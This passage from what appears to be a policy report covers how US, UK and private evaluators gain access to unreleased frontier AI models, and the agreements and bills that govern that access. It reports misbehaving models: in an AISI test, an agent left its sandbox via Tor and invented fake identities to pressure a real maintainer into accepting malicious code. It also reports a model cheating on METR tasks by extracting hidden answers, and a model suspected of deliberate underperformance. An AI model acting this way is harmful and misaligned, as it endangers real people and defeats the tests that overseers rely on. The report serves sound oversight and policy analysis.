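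The same story reports that the government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many writers still use the old name.

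#### Models that anyone can download

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model with downloadable weights. In 2025, it ran several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own servers and published detailed results in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

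CAISI decides how long to test such a model and doesn't have to negotiate over publication, but it gets the model only when everyone else does.

This difference in access can distort the public record. CAISI can publish a Chinese model's failures without risking future access, but a harsh report on an unreleased American model could make its developer less cooperative next time. A lack of published failures therefore isn't evidence of safety when comparing the two countries' models.

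### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary route to unreleased models. This one concerns only hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it should work:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, for the hacking ability of AI models.
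2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
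5. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days are about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's example of 20. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply.

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI about biological weapons, for example, and with the NSA about cyberattacks.

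Under Section 3(c), the order can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a private evaluator rejected as a trusted partner, for example, couldn't sue over the decision.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points out that it builds a lasting structure, with classified benchmarks and a review period before release. Congress could make this review compulsory more quickly than it could create a new one.

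Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government had finalised the voluntary framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into several companies' systems. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but much less for the rules on who gets access and for how long.

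#### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA director's power both to set the threshold for a covered frontier model and to decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency able to catch a mistake. If the benchmark misses a new type of attack, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and never enter the 30-day review. Liu also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

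Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. They don't depend on money from AI developers, because their government agreements restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

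The proposal would make the tests more reliable, but a developer could still decline to take part. It would also add another step to a review that is limited to 30 days. Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

Developers do not have to sign agreements with CAISI, and those that do face no known penalty for withholding a model. Developers also have no known duty to act on what CAISI finds. If CAISI discovered that an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, it could warn the developer and other agencies, but nothing in the published description of the agreements would let it delay the release.

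Developers have other reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer, and MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon recently made deals with major technology companies. Officials can also make requests that a company would find awkward to refuse. The administration asked American developers not to give new models to the UK's AISI before release, but has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Informal pressure can therefore be used to restrict outside testing as well as to encourage it.

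Some observers think this pressure already amounts to a system of approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, practice differs from the president's order, which expressly avoids creating such a requirement. Under an informal system, a developer can't appeal against a decision that was never officially made, and an evaluator has no rule to cite if the government loses interest.

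#### The accord of September 2026

In September, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", and six companies signed a White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its four commitments originally had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that by 31 December they would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

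These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitment is only to "hire an external auditor", so a company could fulfil it by signing a contract on 31 December. That contract will determine whether the auditor may test a model, read internal reports or publish anything. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, isn't among the six companies.

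#### The case for voluntary testing

Agreements can take effect faster than laws, which is a good argument for them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the same month the US institute (now CAISI) signed its first two agreements. The Commission couldn't order access to a model until August 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST also says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough for rapid responses to new developments. A statute that listed the required forms of access in 2024 might well have left out reasoning text or the tools that agents use.

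Another argument is trust. A developer may be more willing to hand over a version without safeguards, or to talk frankly about a weakness, if the agency can't fine it. Developers have often given CAISI such versions, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because they might do so just as often if the law required it.

The government also has knowledge that private evaluators lack. An evaluator may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. Voluntary agreements solve this problem by allowing testing in classified environments, but a law could require the same tests in the same facilities.

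Critics object mainly that developers control the extent of voluntary testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders in a letter that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They argued that developers had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Under a voluntary system, developers can withhold such models from evaluators.

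CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but neither would give the public access to the findings. A law requiring AI companies to give CAISI access wouldn't solve this problem either unless it also protected the centre's right to publish.

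### What state laws require

The three state laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. So far, they have mainly made developers publish information about themselves.

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must also publish safety frameworks but have only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

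California's law requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but it neither requires them to use any nor gives evaluators a right to see their models. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when it releases a model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so, though this may embarrass it if its rivals all use evaluators.

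*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. For example, if California accepted a single vague sentence from developers about outside evaluators, they would have little reason to write more for other governments.

#### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

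An annual audit of a company differs from an evaluation of a model. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its safety framework mostly needs records: test results, incident reports, and notes of who approved a release and why. The auditor might never send the model a prompt. An audit could confirm that a company ran all the hacking tests it had promised, while an evaluator with access to the model might find that those tests were too easy.

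The audits can still help evaluators. If a developer publicly claimed that an outside team had four weeks with a model when it had only eight days, an auditor might discover the discrepancy. But the duty benefits the auditor that carries out the annual review, and gives no right of access to a university laboratory that suspects a flaw in a model.

### What the federal bills would change

Federal lawmakers first considered replacing these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws. In exchange, the draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*.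 That is ten times its present budget. CAISI would also have licensed independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' safety measures.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives proposed in July, developed this idea further. Its first version would also have blocked new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its stated targets were the three state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable political shift.

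The other two proposals are newer. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

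| Proposal | Who would get access | To what | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | In the July version, unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time | Daily fines and emergency orders in the July version; no binding federal safety standards in the revised one |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models awaiting approval | No release without approval |
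| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary could block a release; civil penalties |

#### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed picture of how compulsory access might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill sorts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. All must publish reports on their new models. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also need a published framework and an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.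 Only about five companies would be in the top tier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

The verifier would have to judge whether, given the developer's safeguards, the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. CAISI's agreements have no known process by which a finding could lead to such an order.

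The summary promises the verifier "materials, records, and assessments" but doesn't expressly mention the model. A developer could argue that this covers only documents, and the verifier could reply that it must assess the risks of the models themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the July bill, gives the verifier's reading some support. It requires an applicant for a licence to submit the benchmarks and technologies it plans to use, which would make little sense if it could only read reports. Still, an express right to a helpful-only version of the model or to its activations would avoid the dispute.

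The bill removes one legal obstacle to outside testing. Under the bill, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving an evaluator access to an unreleased model would therefore not trigger the duties that come with a release.

The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

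Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, but the developers hire them, and the market has about five customers, so a verifier can't easily afford to lose one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence. Those reports could reveal a problem, but they wouldn't give verifiers another source of income.

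A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million per day for each violation of the verification rules, so a single violation that kept its verifier out for 100 days could cost $100 million. The EU's maximum fine is much higher for a big company, but a daily fine is better suited to getting access while the model still matters. Even so, $1 million a day might not be enough to make a company that earns billions of dollars a month comply.

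The July bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, which lists it as H.R. 9925.

#### Approval and embedded evaluators

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could solve the problem of developers refusing access to evaluators, even without fines, because a developer that refused would presumably not get approval. The requirement would have less effect on models that companies use only internally, unless it covered those too.

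The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees or customers use them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require a developer to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and maintain human oversight. To check those limits, evaluators would have to test internal models repeatedly rather than once before release.

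*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a November outline of the bill, describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so the details could change.

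#### Arguments over compulsory testing

The centre-left think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting and considers assigning it either to CAISI, which could hold back unsafe models, or to licensed private verifiers. CAISI already has experience and access to classified information, but it runs on $10 million a year and would need far more money and staff. Private verifiers could grow faster, but they would depend on fees from the companies they check.

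A more fundamental objection is that the necessary tests may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, such as evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law could therefore guarantee access without anyone agreeing on what a model must do to pass. This is a good reason to let the regulator update the methods, but a weaker reason to postpone access, because evaluators need capable models to develop better tests.

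A federal law could also make matters worse. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic has voluntarily given outside evaluators unusually deep access, but a company can favour doing so and still prefer a law that requires little.

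Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current proposals but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, embedded evaluators might not have a legal right to enter a company until July 2028. Until then, they would need the developer's consent, as CAISI does today.

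## The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading companies and that only legislation could change this. Like its American counterpart, CAISI, AISI therefore gets unreleased models by agreement. The British agreements are easier to study because the government has published the full text of four memoranda with developers.

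### The Bletchley undertakings

AISI grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten governments, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023). They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and accepted that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

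The statement doesn't oblige any company to hand over a model, and it doesn't mention which versions testers should get or how long they should have. The UK made the most concrete commitment by launching the institute and planning to have its tests ready for models due in 2024. Companies still decided whether to submit a model, although a UK government press release presented the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety "solely with the companies".

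The statement also gives governments the role of ensuring external tests of models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading models are developed in the United States. Countries where companies deploy a model remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, which gave Britain a reason to test American models but no means of obtaining them.

Developers were slow to act on the statement. In April 2024, Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), written on Google DeepMind's behalf, states that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since November 2023, but doesn't distinguish tests before release from tests after it.

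### What the four memoranda promise

The memoranda mostly concern economic cooperation, such as AI in public services, and each has only a short passage on AISI. The first is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025). Under it, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI. The memorandum doesn't describe the terms of that partnership.

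The wording in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is weaker. Cooperation with Cohere, a Canadian developer, "may include exploring research collaborations" with AISI. Cohere made a firmer promise to give its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also uses "may" in its key provision.

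Only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises AISI access to models:

| Developer and date | Model access for AISI | Information | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | No clause | Joint research on capabilities and security risks | No clause |
| Cohere, June 2025 | No clause | Possible joint research | No clause |
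| OpenAI, July 2025 | No clause | Possible "technical information sharing programme" | No clause |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "priority technical access to its frontier models" | "enhanced technical information exchange", including signs of faster AI progress | Data protection law applies; personal data needs a separate agreement |

The memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access", which could mean access before other outsiders, access before release, or deeper access than customers have. It also doesn't set a testing time or mention model weights or versions without safeguards. Google DeepMind could give AISI API access to a new model one day before release and argue that it had kept its promise. The arrangement lasts 36 months, so it should run until late 2028.

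All four memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding", so the government couldn't sue under them if a developer refused access. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so AISI and a developer can still sign a contract for a particular test, for example to keep trade secrets confidential. None of the memoranda deals with publishing results, so the contract would have to cover that too.

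The government is also a large customer, but the memoranda make it harder to use its purchasing as leverage. Under Google DeepMind's memorandum, participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. This protects fair competition, but it also stops ministers from openly rewarding a company for giving AISI good access.

Microsoft announced a more recent agreement with AISI in May 2026, together with its agreement with CAISI. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research with AISI on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. Microsoft and AISI will also study how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

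### What the access has produced

In 2024, the British and American governments agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Late that year, their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes routinely got around Sonnet's built-in safeguards.

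In 2025, both institutes also worked together to try to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the companies provided access voluntarily. One of AISI's stated aims was to help developers "strengthen the security of their systems". This gives a company a selfish reason to cooperate, since skilled attackers test its systems and report to it first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests.

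AISI can also combine results from many models. In May 2026, it reported that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, each year. The newest models were well above the trend. A result like this is useful to ministers and need not expose any one company's secrets, but customers can't use it to judge which model is safe to use.

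#### The tests of July 2026

In the best-documented AISI test, agents with live internet access went beyond the limits of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities.

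AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that an agent acted against real people or organisations in ten of them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In one run, the model invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

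AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, naming the models and admitting that its own choices had partly enabled their behaviour. In October it published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

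AISI can therefore publish unflattering findings about a partner's model. This case is weaker evidence that it could publish a bad result before a release over the developer's objection, because Anthropic released its own analysis on the same day as AISI's follow-up, and AISI had to explain an incident it had helped cause.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

In early September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

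On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is less clear what OpenAI did because the company declined to comment.

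According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". That resembles the division of labour in the Bletchley statement, under which each government looks after the testing of models developed in its own country.

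The Trump administration had reversed its position by 11 October, after Narayan lobbied privately, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI as withholding models. If Google DeepMind had also withheld them, it did not keep its promise of "priority" access when Washington first asked it to stop.

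Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models. The press reported on 9 September that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, 32 days before the reversal. By then, Opus 5.5 had been out for almost three weeks, so any AISI test would have come too late to influence its release.

Anthropic's memorandum contains no promise about access, so Anthropic did not break one. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK, a technology agreement, the two governments undertook to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI through work on measurement, better understanding of the most advanced models and exchanges of staff, but each could do all of this without letting the other test its companies' models.

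### Should AISI have a legal right to test?

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government later postponed the bill. In early December 2026, AISI still had no power to demand access to a model, and the government's latest announcements did not include such a power.

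In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of several tests, Narayan announced money for biosecurity and for responding to incidents with AI agents, but no testing power. Narayan thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. If so, better containment is more urgent than a new right of access, though an outside evaluator could help check it.

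On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Within the UK, however, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The November Budget also provided another £500 million for a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI. More money lets AISI run more tests but doesn't oblige developers to supply their models.

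The main bill before Parliament relevant to AI security is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers essential services such as health and energy, along with data centres and managed IT providers, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but AISI would gain no right to examine the model that agent runs on.

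#### What compulsion could achieve

The events of the autumn are the best argument for a statutory power. A developer with a legal duty to AISI couldn't abandon that duty just because another government asked. The duty might also help a company in its dealings with the US government, since it could reply that British law left it no choice.

But the duty's effect would depend largely on what triggered it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would probably have covered Opus 5.5. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it. A broader duty to submit every unreleased model would be hard to enforce against a company whose servers and senior staff are in California, especially if the US government turned its request into an order. The developer could also delay releasing its models in Britain or decide not to release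 them there.

Opponents of compulsory access can point to the cooperation AISI gets voluntarily. Isaac and Larter describe an exchange of "proprietary models, data and ideas", joint publications, and shared research on monitoring a model's reasoning. A law that requires a company to give access to a model on a certain date can't easily make the company's engineers share ideas. As with CAISI, the threat of a fine could also make developers less open.

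This objection applies more to joint research than to testing, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model shortly before the Commission gained the power to require it. One case proves little, but a power that a regulator rarely uses may encourage voluntary access rather than replace it.

After AISI's own incident, a developer that had to hand over a model without safeguards could also reasonably ask who would pay if the model attacked someone during a test. AISI has since restricted internet access, strengthened the isolation of its test systems and begun to monitor tests as they run. Those steps reduce the risk, but a law would still need a rule on liability.

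Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British testing industry, partly by setting requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify those firms. Certification wouldn't give them access to a closed model either, but the government could refuse to buy a model for a power grid or a hospital unless its developer let a certified firm test it. The purchase contract would then give the evaluator access that no British statute provides.

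## Contracts between developers and private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate with a developer before they can test its unreleased models. Their contract determines what they see and what they may tell the public. Both sides usually keep the contract secret, so most evidence about its terms comes from notes that evaluators attach to their reports.

### What the evaluator gets to examine

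The scope of the work determines which questions an evaluator can answer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release, it mainly measured what the model could do. It paid less attention to the model's tendencies, which it considered a less important limit on catastrophic risk for now. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR instead checked Anthropic's written argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. It asked more than two dozen questions and drew on tests it had run for other purposes. Someone who knew only that METR had "reviewed" Opus 4.6 might wrongly assume that it had run new tests.

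The version an evaluator receives also matters, because if the developer keeps training the model after the test, the results may not hold for the model that customers get. In February 2025, a week before the release of GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint of the model (a version saved during training). OpenAI's terms for Sol were better in this respect because METR received the final version, along with a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought.

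Too little information can also weaken an evaluator's findings. METR reported in April 2025 that it could not rule out deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 model and lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

With Sol, METR had more information but still couldn't get a firm result. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

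| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was METR's main conclusion about risk, and it may well be right, but because it relies partly on the developer's own figures, it is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been.

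### How long the work lasts

METR said it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Its results are therefore stronger evidence of o3's abilities than of its limits. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test a forthcoming model, although OpenAI denied compromising on safety, according to *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

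Short tests continued in 2026, when SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5. METR listed what OpenAI gave it for the Sol evaluation but did not say how many days it had. That would be useful to know, because with enough time METR might have repaired the tasks that Sol exploited and rerun them.

The timetable for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report is public. Anthropic shared a draft of the report on 11 February, and METR returned its first review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR submitted its updated review for approval the next day.

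By the time of METR's review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks, so the review came too late to affect the original release. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator who has to reach a conclusion before release doesn't have that evidence.

Some contracts allow longer work on a narrower subject. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in which staff attacked the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally. Staff found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

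### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Developers have good reasons to demand secrecy, because an evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, when it plans to release the next one and how to get around its safeguards. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know a model's abilities, the evaluation schedule or even which developer they are working with, and they use codenames to discuss the work.

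Limiting which of an evaluator's staff can see confidential information reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the work. If the evaluation itself is secret, a developer with a veto over publication could suppress an unfavourable report without anyone outside noticing. The published reports might then give too favourable a picture.

#### What developers can remove or block

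Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of Opus 4.6. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, it could also remove sensitive details, although METR was free to indicate where Anthropic had removed them. But Anthropic let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way, so people would have noticed if the result had never appeared. METR wants future contracts to limit the developer to redactions.

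In the end, METR reworded only one minor criticism. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that its goals were unlikely to be very different. METR had private information about the changes in scale and training, and thought those changes might be too large for the argument to hold. Readers can see the disagreement but don't have the facts to decide who is right. According to METR, none of its major conclusions depended on the missing details.

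OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its Sol evaluation. They informally understood with METR that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had included the same note about OpenAI's approval in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

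Under terms like these, deeper access gives the developer more control over what the evaluator publishes. If METR had found a dangerous ability in the public version of Sol, it could have published the finding after the model's release, but OpenAI could have blocked publication if the evidence had come only from the railfree version or the raw chain of thought. Developers have little reason to block good news, so a reassuring conclusion from private evidence deserves more caution than an alarming one.

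A developer's review can make a report harder to check even if it doesn't change the conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what a developer's review had removed from one report, apparently the one on GPT-5. The cuts included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato says the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, but an outside researcher would have needed the extracts to check whether METR had interpreted the reasoning correctly.

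In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of them. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR.

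| METR's work in 2026 | What it received | Time | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to questions | Two weeks for the first review, three in total | Redactions and a general veto |
| Pilot with four developers | Internal models with chains of thought, non-public evidence | February to March | Approval of non-public evidence only |
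| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and railfree versions, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Not disclosed | Approval of the post; could block risk conclusions based on non-public information |

#### Whether evaluators publish bad news

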